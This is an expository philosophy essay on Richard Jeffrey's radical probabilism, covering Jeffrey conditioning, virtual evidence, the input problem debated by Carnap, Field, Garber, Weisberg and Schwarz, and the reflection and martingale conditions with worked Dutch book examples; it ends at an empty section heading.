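# Radical probabilism and the physical sources of belief change

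## What does radical probabilism say, and what does it leave out?

Radical probabilism is a view about how a rational agent may change its beliefs. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) developed it as a variant of Bayesianism, the family of theories on which belief comes in degrees that should obey the laws of probability. Most Bayesians also hold that an agent learns by becoming certain of something and then adjusting its other beliefs to fit. Jeffrey held instead that an agent can move rationally from one set of degrees of belief to another without becoming certain of anything new, and without following a rule that it could have stated beforehand.

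### Credences and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The laws of probability limit which credences an agent can combine, so an agent with credence 0.3 that a piece of cloth is green must have credence 0.7 that it isn't.

The best-known argument for obeying these laws uses betting. An agent with credence 0.6 that it will rain should regard 60p as a fair price, buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Suppose the same agent also has credence 0.6 that it will *not* rain. A bookie can then sell it a £1 ticket on each outcome for a total of £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 20p whether or not it rains. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The bookie needs to know only the agent's credences, not the weather, which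 is why many philosophers take the loss as a sign that something is wrong with the credences themselves.

The agent also has conditional credences. Its credence in A given E, written $P(A|E)$, is its credence in A on the supposition that E is true, usually defined as the ratio $P(A \& E)/P(E)$. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns E for certain should set its new credence in A to its old credence in A given E.

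A shopper wonders whether a cloth will match the curtains at home (proposition A). The shopper's credence in A is 0.8 given that the cloth is green, and 0.2 given that it isn't. If the shopper carries the cloth to the window and becomes certain that it is green, conditionalization puts the new credence in A at 0.8.

It's easy to slide past the fact that the ratio definition relates credences held at *one* time, while conditionalization relates credences held at two. Getting from one to the other takes extra assumptions. Abram Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, an essay that reconstructs Jeffrey's view for readers used to standard Bayesianism, lists five assumptions behind the standard picture:

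1. The agent has different credences at different times, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on.
2. At each time, its credences obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns, give it reason to change its credences.
4. Once the agent has made an observation, it is certain of it.
5. Observing E leaves the credences conditional on E as they were. (This is "rigidity".)

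Conditionalization follows from these assumptions. After observing E the agent has $P_2(E) = 1$, so its new credence in A equals its new credence in A given E, which by rigidity equals its old credence in A given E, $P_1(A|E)$. Since only observations can prompt a change, every rational change has this form. Jeffrey called this position "dogmatic probabilism". A radical probabilist keeps the first two assumptions and gives up the other three as general requirements. According to Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point from which an agent should begin learning about the world. On this view, probabilistic judgment is basic and does not rest on anything more certain.

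### The cloth in dim light

Jeffrey's case against certainty rests on ordinary perception, and his standard example is a cloth seen in poor light. Demski turns the example into an invented dialogue, in which a dogmatic probabilist has glanced at the cloth and become 80% confident that it is red. The dogmatic probabilist insists that the 80% must be based on some fully certain observation, and the Jeffrey character asks which one.

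"I looked at the cloth" isn't certain, because the thing was only very probably a cloth. "I had an experience" may be certain, but it would have been just as certain if the cloth had looked blue, so conditioning on it can't explain a shift towards red. The photons that hit the retina would explain the shift, but nobody has detailed knowledge of them. The dogmatist then appeals to the activity of the rods and cones. But the retina processes that activity, sharpening contrast and colour, before any message leaves the eye. The message then travels down a noisy optic nerve to the visual cortex, whose first area reworks it before passing it on.

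So the shopper is not certain of any candidate that is informative enough to favour one colour over another.

A reasonable reply is that a camera may be unreliable, but its output is still a definite fact. The agent can be certain of the output, stay uncertain about the light, and account for the unreliability in its credences about how the output depends on the light. The cloth example does not refute this reply. But the agent now needs credences, in advance, about all the ways the channel might distort the signal, and in a brain it is hard to tell where the channel ends and the reasoner begins. Demski concedes that Jeffrey doesn't really solve this boundary problem either, but thinks his abstraction fits better with the lack of a clear boundary.

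The example makes it look arbitrary to build observations that are certain into the definition of rational learning, but it doesn't prove that they never occur. Jeffrey's framework still allows them as a special case.

### Jeffrey conditioning

If the glance makes nothing certain, the shopper needs another way to revise other beliefs in response. Suppose the glance raises the shopper's credence in "green" (G) from 0.3 to 0.6. How should this change the shopper's credence in A, the proposition that the cloth matches the curtains?

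Jeffrey's answer, now called Jeffrey conditioning, is

$$P_2(A) = P_2(G)\,P_1(A|G) + P_2(\neg G)\,P_1(A|\neg G).$$

By the laws of probability, credence in A is a weighted average of credence in A given green and credence in A given not green, where the weights are the credences in green and not green. Under rigidity, the conditional credences stay the same when the weights change, so the new credence in A is the average of the old conditional credences using the new weights.

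The glance raised credence in A from $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$ to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. If the glance had raised credence in "green" to 1, the formula would have given 0.8, the same as conditionalization. With more than two alternatives (green, blue, violet), the sum has more terms.

The calculation depends on rigidity, which requires the glance to bear on the curtains only through the colour. If the glance also suggested a coarse weave, and the curtains are silk, then the credence in a match given green has dropped below 0.8, and 0.56 is too high. Bradley argues that such failures occur whenever a change in belief gives the agent grounds for changing a conditional belief, or the other way round. He also thinks that a change in conditional belief can be basic, with no learned fact behind it. He concludes that conditioning methods are tools in an "art of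 judgment", not valid rules of inference.

The 0.6 is also an input to the formula, and Jeffrey conditioning doesn't explain why it is 0.6 rather than 0.7. Philosophers call this the input problem.

### The same change as virtual evidence

There is a second way to describe what the glance did, and for many purposes it is the better one. Before the glance the odds on green were 3 to 7. Afterwards they were 6 to 4. Dividing the new odds by the old gives

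$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.3/0.7} = 3.5.$$

The shopper's credences have changed *as if* the shopper had learned something 3.5 times as probable when the cloth is green as when it isn't. This kind of update is called virtual evidence. It is specified only by its likelihood ratio, and the agent learns no proposition in their own probability space. Multiplying the credence in green by 3.5 and the credence in not green by 1 gives 1.05 and 0.7, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they sum to 1. Credence in A becomes 0.56, as before.

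For a single update the two descriptions are equivalent, but they can give different results over several updates. Suppose a friend who knows the curtains makes an encouraging remark, and the shopper treats the remark as an instruction to set credence in A to 0.7. If the glance comes first and the remark second, Jeffrey conditioning leaves green at 0.68 and A at 0.70. In the opposite order it leaves green at 0.60 and A at 0.76. The results differ because the strength of evidence implied by "set green to 0.6" depends on the starting credence. Starting from 0.3, the instruction multiplies the odds by 3.5, but after the remark green is already at about 0.47, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. Updates specified as likelihood ratios give the same result in either order, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

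According to Demski, Jeffrey regarded this kind of order-dependence as a defect and used similar examples to motivate virtual evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also preferred virtual evidence to Jeffrey's rule in the book that introduced many researchers to Bayesian networks, which break a large probability distribution into linked small ones.

Virtual evidence is useful when an agent can't inspect the basis for an opinion. In Demski's example, the owner of an artefact wants to know whether it comes from Earth or from ancient aliens. A metallurgist runs tests that the owner doesn't understand and reports a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for Earth. An anthropologist judges the style of the carving and reports a ratio of 1 to 2. If the two judgments are independent of each other and of what the owner already believed, the ratios multiply to 2 to 1, and the owner's prior odds of 3 to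 1 become 6 to 1 without the owner learning what either expert saw.

A dogmatic probabilist can't quite accept all this and carry on as before, because the ratio definition of $P(A|E)$ requires E to be a proposition to which the agent assigns a credence, and virtual evidence isn't one. The agent could add a proposition such as "an update of strength 3.5 occurred" and condition on that, but then they haven't used Bayes' theorem to work out how far to move their credences. In the cloth example, the 3.5 was calculated from the 0.6.

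This trick works for any change of credences that raises none of them from zero. If we divide the possibilities finely enough, every such change is a case of Jeffrey conditioning, or of virtual evidence. Demski points this out and adds that there may be little point in looking at things that way. That seems right, because a description that fits every such change doesn't help an agent choose which one to make.

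### Updates that follow no rule known in advance

Jeffrey's most radical step was to drop rigidity too. An agent has worked out some responses beforehand, but not others. In Demski's illustration, a person might already know that if they saw a UFO land in the yard, they would conclude that they were hallucinating. The same person might have no idea what a convincing proof of a famous open conjecture would lead them to think until they sat down and considered it. Demski calls changes of this second kind "fluid updates", in which no plan fixes the response and conditional credences may change as well.

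But isn't there a Dutch book against anyone who departs from conditionalization? There is one, and the details matter. Suppose the shopper has the credences above (0.3 in green, 0.8 in a match given green) but will respond to learning "green" by lowering credence in a match to 0.6 instead of raising it to 0.8. A bookie who knows this offers two tickets:

- For 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if the cloth matches, with a full refund if it turns out not to be green.
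- For 6p, a ticket that pays 20p if the cloth is green.

Both prices are fair by the shopper's current credences. If the cloth isn't green, the shopper gets the 80p back and loses 6p overall. If it is green, the shopper makes 14p on the colour ticket but now values the other ticket at 60p and sells it back to the bookie at a 20p loss, so the overall loss is again 6p.

Now suppose the bookie doesn't know how the shopper will respond. If the shopper's credence in a match had risen to 0.9, the bookie would have had to pay 90p for a ticket sold at 80p. The opposite bets would have made a profit, but the bookie has to choose before finding out. Without knowing the update in advance, the bookie can't guarantee a profit, so there is no Dutch book.

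A neurologist who had studied the shopper's brain closely enough to predict the drop to 0.6 could still make money from the shopper's bets. That wouldn't show a fault in the shopper's credences, because a Dutch book is supposed to expose such a fault without the bookie knowing anything the agent doesn't. So the argument for conditionalization, as Demski restates it, applies to agents who know how they will update. Such an agent must conditionalize if it learns its evidence with certainty. If its evidence is uncertain, it must still respect rigidity, which leads to Jeffrey conditioning. Neither requirement applies to an agent that can't anticipate how it will update.

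The dogmatist in Demski's dialogue understandably objects that some mechanism in the brain produces updates, and epistemology ought to supply a formula for updating well. Any formula is predictable, the dogmatist argues, so its updates should be rigid after all. Jeffrey's character answers that useful advice needn't be a formula. Demski's own answer seems stronger. A rule can be definite, and the agent can know the rule, yet the agent may be unable to tell what it will output until the computation has finished. For example, someone who applies a rough test to a large number and comes to think it very probably prime has changed their mind by calculating, with no new observation of the world. Demski finds radical probabilism hard to motivate without cases like this, and is surprised that Jeffrey arrived at it without them, apparently because he wanted to generalize and refused to accept unjustified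 assumptions.

Radical probabilism still doesn't allow an agent to raise its credence in a possibility from zero in a single step, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Suppose an agent has credence 0 in A. It should be willing to give a bookie a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and ask nothing in return. If its credence later rises to 0.2, it will pay 20p to get the ticket back. The bookie can't lose and may gain.

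Further constraints apply to the whole belief sequence, meaning the successive credence assignments $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on. An important one is reflection, which roughly requires that an agent who found out its own future credence would adopt it now. But in any single step, almost any change to credences that start above zero is permissible.

### Where the updates come from

A dogmatic probabilist has to explain where an agent's initial credences come from; given those and the observations, conditionalization determines all later credences. A radical probabilist faces a comparable question at every step. In a section of *Radical Probabilism* on this question, Demski compares an agent's beliefs to a small particle suspended in a fluid and jostled by strong and weak forces. Jeffrey describes how the particle may move, but the fluid, where the interesting processes presumably occur, "remains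 a mystery". Demski does not give a full answer, but mentions logical induction, an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical sentences and revises them over time, as one fully detailed answer.

Demski requires the agent to trust only the next output of a "virtuous epistemic process", Demski's term for the continuation of one's own thinking as opposed to a disruption of it. If a drug scrambled someone's credences overnight, a radical probabilist needn't defer to the result.

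A commenter on Demski's follow-up essay, *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), found this unsatisfying and made three complaints.

- The radical probabilist trusts the sequence $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ but gives no account of what produces it. The formalism has a free parameter where the virtuous process should go. That *allows* for the difference between thinking and being drugged, but doesn't explain it.
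- One can insist that the trusted sequence isn't identical with any particular physical process. In the commenter's words, "that just leaves a big questionmark for bridging laws", the principles that would connect the sequence to brains or machines.
- To check whether there are Dutch books against a virtuous epistemic process, an agent has to be able to identify the future members of the sequence. The commenter couldn't rule out a process that avoids every Dutch book without knowing where they are, and without doing so in some trivial way, but thought it "a pretty heavy demand".

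## Can a rule say how an experience should change beliefs?

Jeffrey conditioning works out the consequences of a change in credence, but something else has to supply the change. Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered loosening conditionalization in much the same way, but dropped the idea because he couldn't say how an experience fixes the new credences. Jeffrey later printed the letters in an essay for Maxwell and Anderson's *Induction, Probability, and Confirmation* (1975). Schwarz traces the input problem to this exchange in *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) and reports that nobody has found a plausible answer since.

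Schwarz had illustrated the problem in a 2013 blog post, *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*. Someone looks at the tea leaves in a cup and becomes convinced that the stock market is about to collapse. Nothing they believed beforehand supported a collapse, or any link between tea leaves and share prices. The new belief is plainly irrational, but given a credence of 0.9 in a collapse, Jeffrey's formula adjusts all the other credences to fit. The formula follows from the laws of probability as long as the conditional credences stay the same, so Schwarz thinks it isn't really a rule for learning. An agent that obeys it has only kept its credences coherent, whereas a chemist who dips a litmus strip into a solution can't draw just any coherent conclusion from the colour.

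A full answer to Carnap would be a function that takes an experience and the agent's credences just before it, and returns the set of alternatives that the experience bears on directly and the new credence in each. "The same experience" has to mean the same events in the sense organs, or the same way of seeming to the agent. If we instead counted two experiences as the same whenever they justify the same beliefs, we would need to know which beliefs each experience justifies before we could use the function, which is what we wanted the function to determine.

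### Attaching numbers to experiences

The simplest proposal assigns fixed new credences to each kind of experience, so that a certain kind of glance always sets the credence that a cloth is green to 0.6. This ignores what the agent already knew. Suppose a shopper has seen the cloth in daylight and has credence 0.95 that it is green. If she then glimpses it in a dim room, she would have to lower her credence to 0.6 even though it looked green.

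The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that an experience should fix the *strength* of the update instead. Each kind of experience has its own likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor, and multiplies the odds by that ratio, whatever they were before. With a factor of 3.5, a shopper who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.6 after the glance, and the shopper who saw the cloth in daylight moves from 0.95 to about 0.985. This is much better because the result now depends on prior beliefs.

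Daniel Garber replied in 1980 with a case in which the agent looks again. Suppose the shopper glances at the cloth three times from the same spot, in the same light, and has the same experience each time. Each glance multiplies the odds on green by 3.5, so credence in green goes from 0.3 to 0.6, then to 0.84, then to 0.95. If the shopper keeps glancing, they will become almost certain of the colour, even though they can barely see the cloth. But the shopper learns almost nothing from the second and third glances, since they repeat the first, and a look from a different angle would deserve more weight.

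A defender of Field's idea could give the later glances a factor close to 1. That gets the right answer, but the kind of experience no longer fixes the factor, which also depends on what the agent has already seen. James Hawthorne accepted this consequence in 2004, in a model where the inputs to Jeffrey conditioning depend on the present experience, the old credences and earlier experiences. Schwarz finds it unattractive because an agent's present credences then no longer capture everything in its past that affects its future learning. Two agents with identical credences may need different updates after the same new experience, so applying the rule requires a record of each agent's earlier experiences.

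In 1980 Brian Skyrms described a different device. Ordinary conditionalization can have the same effect as Jeffrey conditioning if the agent conditions on a proposition about its own new credence, such as "I am now 60% confident that the cloth is green". The shopper then does learn something for certain. But as Schwarz points out, Skyrms's device leaves open why the new credence is 60%, so the input problem isn't peculiar to Jeffrey. Anyone who says that agents learn by becoming certain of a proposition also has to say which proposition a given experience makes certain.

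### Order, and Weisberg's first argument

In the previous section, the order of the glance and the friend's remark mattered because each had a smaller Bayes factor when it came second. The remark, for example, multiplied the odds on a match by about 3.8 when it came first and by about 1.8 when it came second. If we hold the factors fixed at 3.5 for the glance and 1.83 for the remark, the shopper ends up giving green a probability of 0.68 and a match 0.70 in either order.

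Carl Wagner proved a general version of this in 2002. Under some weak conditions, two Jeffrey updates on different sets of alternatives lead to the same final credences in either order if and only if each update has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second.

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Jonathan Weisberg used Wagner's theorem to argue that the input problem has no solution. The order of many pairs of experiences shouldn't matter, for instance whether the shopper hears the friend's remark just before or just after the glance. Suppose each experience has its own set of alternatives, colour for the glance and matching for the remark. By Wagner's theorem, the order will make no difference only if each experience has the same Bayes factors wherever it falls in the sequence. That requirement is Field's proposal, which is unacceptable.

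*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* finds two gaps in this argument. Garber's counterexample involves repeated updates on the same alternatives, green and not green, a case where the conditions of Wagner's theorem don't hold. To complete the argument, Weisberg would need a case where the theorem applies and Field's rule still goes wrong.

The other gap seems more serious. Weisberg assumes that an experience always bears directly on the same set of alternatives, whatever the agent already believes. But if you know that the cloth is green and aren't sure about the lighting, you learn about the lighting when you glance at the cloth. If you know about the lighting and aren't sure of the colour, you learn about the colour instead. So the set of alternatives you should update on after an experience can depend on whether that experience comes first or second.

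### The tricky lighting

Weisberg's second argument is meant to identify the cause of the problem raised in the first. It concerns undercutting defeaters, which are information that removes the support a reason gives to a conclusion without itself counting against that conclusion. The shopper glances at the cloth and becomes fairly confident that it is green. Then an assistant mentions that the shop's lighting makes all sorts of cloth look green. The shopper's credence that the cloth is green should fall.

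Suppose that the shopper starts with credence 0.3 in green and 0.2 in tricky lighting, and treats the two as independent, because before the glance, learning about the lamps would give no evidence about the cloth's color. The glance raises green to 0.6 by Jeffrey conditioning on green and not green. This update preserves all credences conditional on green or on not green, so credence in tricky lighting is still 0.2 on either supposition, and green and tricky lighting remain independent. When the shopper then learns that the lighting is tricky, credence in green stays at 0.6, so the defeater has no effect.

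Weisberg concluded that Jeffrey conditioning can't accommodate holism, the idea that what an experience supports depends on the agent's other beliefs. David Christensen had raised a related worry about Bayesian theories in 1992.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applied the rule where its precondition, rigidity, clearly fails. Schwarz made the same reply. After the glance, a shopper who supposes that the cloth *isn't* green should think tricky lighting much more likely than before, since something must have made it look green. That changes a conditional credence, so the shopper needs to update on a finer set of alternatives that covers both colour and lighting, rather than colour alone.

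Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the cloth has a 0.7 probability of looking this way if it is green, and the same probability if it isn't green but the lighting is tricky. If it isn't green and the lighting is ordinary, the probability is only 0.075.

| | Before the glance | After, updating on colour only | After, updating on colour and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, ordinary lighting | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
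| Green, tricky lighting | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Not green, ordinary lighting | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Not green, tricky lighting | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Total credence in green | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credence in green given tricky lighting | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Both updates raise credence in green to 0.6. With the finer alternatives, though, credence in tricky lighting also doubles, to 0.4. If the shopper then learns that the lighting is tricky, their credence in green returns to 0.3, where it was before they looked, so the defeater works as it should.

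Philosophers still disagree about how much this reply achieves. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, argues that the case poses no problem for Jeffrey conditioning, or for two rival theories of uncertain belief that Weisberg had later brought into the dispute. Gallow, in a paper of the same year, calls Weisberg's argument compelling. He argues that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule covers evidence whose meaning depends on which theory is true, and he proposes a new rule that does. The two sides are closer than they look. Wagner and Huber are right that Jeffrey's formula, used on suitable alternatives, never forces the wrong answer. But the shopper's decision to bring in the lighting didn't come from the formula, and neither did the four numbers in the last column of the table, which came from assumptions about how likely the look was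 under each condition.

As Schwarz says, the reply also makes Jeffrey's favourite example a bad example of Jeffrey conditioning. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light should update on hypotheses that cover not just its colour but also the lamps, the state of their eyes and whether they are dreaming. One of Jeffrey's main complaints against conditionalization was that nobody can formulate an observation sentence detailed enough to condition on, and these detailed alternatives are not much easier to formulate. If the agent has opinions about only a few things, there may also be no interesting set of alternatives for which rigidity holds.

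Jeffrey saw part of this himself. His formula fits almost any change of credences if the alternatives are fine enough, but an agent that treats every possibility as a separate alternative has to choose every new credence directly. Jeffrey writes in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that to update this way is "simply to start over from scratch". If the shopper has opinions only about colour and lighting, the last column of the table shows an update of this kind.

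### Two glances and one number

Schwarz rejects both of Weisberg's arguments but agrees with the conclusion for his own reasons. If the function Carnap wanted exists, an agent's prior credences and experience together determine the agent's new credences. Schwarz sets aside some ways this could fail that have little to do with perception. For example, practical deliberation can also change beliefs, and the norms of rationality may allow more than one response to the same experience. He then returns to Garber's repeated glance.

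The shopper has just glanced at the cloth, and their credence that it is green has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. An identical second glance should change that credence by almost nothing. Another shopper has never looked at the cloth, but has credence 0.6 in green because of something the assistant said. This shopper's first glance should change their credence. Both shoppers start from 0.6 and have the same experience, but the right response differs.

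The two shoppers will often differ somewhere else in their credences, but they needn't. Suppose the second shopper got all four credences in the last column of the table from testimony. On the same assumptions about how likely the look is, a first glance should take this shopper's credence from 0.6 to about 0.67, while the first shopper's should not change.

Perhaps the first shopper's memory makes the difference. Schwarz considers two versions of this idea. In one, the shopper remembers the first glance, so their credences already contain information about it. But Jeffrey's agents have no sentence that captures exactly what an experience was like. At best, the shopper can be confident of something vague, such as that the cloth looked somewhat more green than blue. Many different experiences fit that description, and after some of them the shopper would still have had something to learn from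 a second glance.

In the other version, the shopper recognizes the second experience as just like the first, without being able to describe either. But this recognition is a belief that the shopper acquires at the second glance, so the function would have to produce it from the shopper's prior credences and the present experience. Neither records exactly what the first glance was like. The two experiences also don't have to match. If a cat has come out from under the table since the first glance, the second experience is noticeably different, but it should still hardly affect what the shopper thinks about the colour.

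A finer set of alternatives, which helped with the defeater, also helps a little here. If we apply fixed Bayes factors to the four combinations of colour and lighting, repeated glances raise credence in green from 0.6 to 0.67 and then 0.68, but never past 0.69, because tricky lighting would produce the same look every time. This removes Garber's runaway confidence, but the step from 0.6 to 0.67 is still a mistake. We could remove it by dividing the alternatives so finely that each one settles exactly what a glance will be like. The first glance would then rule out every alternative on which that experience wouldn't have occurred, and a repeat would rule out nothing more. But an agent that rules out alternatives has become certain that one of the others is true. This is ordinary conditionalization on a proposition that identifies the experience, and Jeffrey set out to do without such propositions.

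Schwarz's second argument concerns why beliefs about the lighting should matter. If a shopper starts with credence 0.8 in tricky lighting instead of 0.2, then on the numbers above, the same glance should raise credence in green from 0.3 to only about 0.34. The natural explanation is that this shopper expected even a blue cloth to look green in that lighting. But that requires prior credences about looks specific enough to distinguish this experience from others with different effects, and Jeffrey's agent isn't supposed to have such credences. If we appeal instead to the *facts* about how a blue cloth would look under these lamps, the right update depends on things the shopper may know nothing about, so it still doesn't follow from prior credences and experience alone.

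Schwarz doesn't regard these arguments as conclusive. Different histories might always leave some trace in a rich enough set of credences, but a trace that reliably separated each experience from all those with different effects would serve as an observation sentence. This is awkward for Jeffrey's defenders, because the function then seems to exist only for agents whose beliefs include what Jeffrey said they could do without.

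### Declining the demand

Jeffrey never gave Carnap the function, and *Bayesianism with a Human Face* suggests that he didn't think he had to. He warns there that "the senses are not telegraph lines" carrying sentences from the world for us to condition on. In an example he borrows from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, someone is about to play a recording of a Shakespeare reading. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think them about equally likely. As soon as you hear the voice, your credence that it is Gielgud's jumps to about 0.9.

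Definite features of the sound caused and justified the jump. But you can't say what they were, and if someone wrote them down in one very long sentence, you wouldn't recognize it as a description of what you had heard. Jeffrey denies that this makes you irrational or leaves you without a good reason. People recognize friends' faces and familiar foods in the same way.

The formula applies only afterwards. Suppose you also think the reader very probably loved Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and probably didn't if he is Gielgud. The voice bears on this only through the reader's identity, so rigidity holds and your credence that the reader loved her should fall. You have to judge for yourself whether rigidity holds. Jeffrey knew of theorems showing that, given the new inputs and rigidity, his formula changes an agent's credences as little as possible, in various senses of "little". He thought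 they showed that the mathematicians had found sensible measures of closeness, not that the formula was justified, since it already followed from coherence wherever rigidity held.

The Gielgud case persuasively shows that the listener needs no formula to judge well. It doesn't show how the listener differs from the tea-leaf reader, who can't put their evidence into a sentence either. Schwarz notes that Jeffrey accepted real norms for changing one's mind in response to perception, so Jeffrey concedes that the tea-leaf reader goes wrong in a way his theory doesn't identify. Lyle Zynda's *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006) defends him against the charge that it is inconsistent to treat probabilities as subjective while regarding some probabilistic judgments as better than others. If the defence works, Jeffrey can consistently call the tea-leaf reader's judgment worse than the listener's,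 but he still has to explain what makes it worse. The obvious explanation is that people are good at recognizing voices and bad at reading tea leaves, but his formula doesn't include that difference.

Another way to decline the demand is to keep conditionalization and assume that the evidence is hidden. An agent might learn in the ordinary way, by becoming certain of propositions, while an onlooker can see only its credences about cloths and lamps. The onlooker sees the agent's credence that the cloth is green rise from 0.3 to 0.6 for no apparent reason. In fact, the agent has become certain of a proposition S, to which it gave probability 0.7 if the cloth was green and 0.2 if it wasn't, and conditioning on S gives 0.6. The onlooker might even be the agent's own reflective self, if S is somewhere in the agent's visual system that reflection can't reach.

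We can always construct such an S if there are finitely many possibilities and the update raises none of them from zero. We divide each possibility's new credence by its old one, then scale all the ratios down by the same factor so that none is above 1. Each scaled ratio serves as the probability of S given that possibility. For the glance, the ratios are 2 and about 0.57, and multiplying both by 0.35 gives 0.7 and 0.2.

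This model handles both of Schwarz's cases easily. A second identical glance changes nothing because the agent already has S, and the lighting matters because the agent has hidden credences about how likely S is under different lamps. Schwarz's own proposal is similar, in that a perceiver becomes certain of something like a bare tag that needn't describe the signal behind it. But anyone who adopts the model gives up Jeffrey's claim that learning needs no certainties, and keeps his picture only as a description of the part of the agent that we can see. They also grant Schwarz's point that the visible credences and the experience don't settle the update. The model also fits learning by calculation badly. A hidden S doesn't help explain how a person comes to think a large number is prime by working it out, because the standard laws of probability would have given the right answer credence 1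 from the start.

The construction is also too easy. Probabilities of 0.35 and 0.1 would have explained the glance just as well as 0.7 and 0.2, so the onlooker can't tell from the shift what the hidden evidence was. The tea-leaf reader can have a hidden S too, some proposition about the pattern in the cup that they secretly thought far more probable if the market was about to collapse. They would then have conditioned correctly, and the fault would lie in the hidden credences that made S seem relevant to share prices.

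## When should an agent trust its own future beliefs?

Even if no rule fixes how an experience should change an agent's beliefs, the agent's expectations about its future beliefs can conflict with its present beliefs. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow, but certain that by this evening they will be only 20% confident, seems to be putting off a conclusion they could already draw. Radical probabilism puts few limits on any single change of belief, so most of its requirements are conditions that rule out cases like this one.

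### Reflection and the martingale condition

Write $P_1(X)$ for an agent's credence in X today and $P_2(X)$ for its credence in X tomorrow. The agent doesn't yet know what $P_2(X)$ will be, so it can treat it as an uncertain quantity, like tomorrow's temperature. Reflection is the requirement that

$$P_1(X \mid P_2(X)=r) = r.$$

On the supposition that its credence tomorrow will be 0.9, the agent's credence in X today should be 0.9 too. The martingale condition concerns only the average:

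$$P_1(X) = E_1[P_2(X)].$$

Here $E_1$ is the expected value, which weights each possible future credence by how probable the agent now thinks it is. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the present one, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

Reflection implies the martingale condition. If there are finitely many credences that the agent might have tomorrow, the laws of probability give

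$$P_1(X) = \sum_r P_1(P_2(X)=r)\,P_1(X \mid P_2(X)=r).$$

By reflection, the last factor is $r$, so the sum becomes $\sum_r P_1(P_2(X)=r)\,r$, which is the expected future credence. For example, an agent that thinks its future credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 should have credence 0.7 now.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in X and expects to end up at 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, but thinks X is 70% likely in either case. Its expected future credence matches its current one, but it doesn't regard its future credence as any guide to whether X is true.

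An agent can meet both conditions and still change its mind dramatically, but they limit how much change it can expect. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 and also expects the martingale condition to hold at every later step, whatever has happened by then. The expected squares of all the changes in its credence then add up to the variance of its final credence. That variance can't exceed $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, because the final credence lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 0.7. A jump of 0.4 contributes 0.16 to this total, so the agent should expect no more than about 1.3 jumps of that size on average, however long it goes on thinking.

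Brian Skyrms used a standard theorem about martingales to argue that such an agent should be certain that its credence will eventually settle down. The usual proof assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive alternatives, an assumption that some subjectivists, including Bruno de Finetti, reject. Sandy Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) examines what happens to the convergence result without it.

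### A Dutch book against expected drift

The best-known argument for the martingale condition uses bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.70 in X, but thinks it equally likely that its credence tomorrow will be 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected future credence is 0.60. A bookie makes two deals with the agent today:

- For 60p, the bookie buys a ticket on which the agent will pay out its own credence in X tomorrow, in pounds.
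- For 70p, the bookie sells the agent a ticket that pays £1 if X is true.

The agent regards both prices as fair, and the bookie is 10p ahead. If the agent's credence tomorrow is 0.9, the agent pays the bookie 90p on the first ticket. The bookie uses the 90p to buy back the ticket on X, which the agent now values at 90p. If the credence is 0.3, the same happens with 30p. In both cases no tickets remain, so the bookie keeps the 10p whether or not X is true. When the expected future credence is higher than the present one, the bookie reverses every purchase and sale.

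The Dutch book for conditionalization only worked against an agent whose response the bookie could predict. Here the bookie only needs to know what the agent believes today, including what it believes about its own future credence. So this argument applies to the fluid updates that the argument for conditionalization couldn't cover, provided that the bookie and the agent can both tell tomorrow which state is the agent's credence in X.

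A bookie can also profit from an agent that gets the average right but violates reflection. Suppose the agent's credence in X is 0.7, it expects that credence to be 0.9 or 0.5 tomorrow, and it thinks X is 70% likely either way. The bookie buys a £1 ticket on X from the agent for 70p, with a refund if the agent's credence tomorrow isn't 0.9. The bookie also sells the agent, for 10p, a ticket that pays 20p if that credence is 0.9. If it is, the agent buys back the ticket on X for 90p, and the bookie's 20p profit covers the payout on the other ticket. If it isn't, the bookie gets the refund and owes nothing on the other ticket. In both cases the bookie is left with 10p.

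Several people arrived at these conditions from different assumptions. The statistician Michael Goldstein derived the martingale condition in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983), where "prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value. He assumed only that people's current statements about their later beliefs must be coherent, even if they can't say how or why those beliefs will change. Bas van Fraassen named and defended reflection in *Belief and the Will* (1984). His Dutch book argument assumes an agent that has exact numerical credences and will trade at whatever credences it comes to have. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, takes coherence over time as basic and derives the martingale condition without any model of how beliefs change. He needs extra assumptions to recover even the ordinary rule for adding the probabilities of exclusive alternatives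 at a single time.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects that the Dutch book for reflection works only if the agent is infallible about its own credences. Suppose the agent's credence tomorrow is 0.8, but it believes its credence is 0.9 and sets its prices accordingly. The first ticket pays the bookie 80p, but the ticket on X costs 90p to buy back, so the bookie no longer has a sure profit.

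### Learning without saying what was learned

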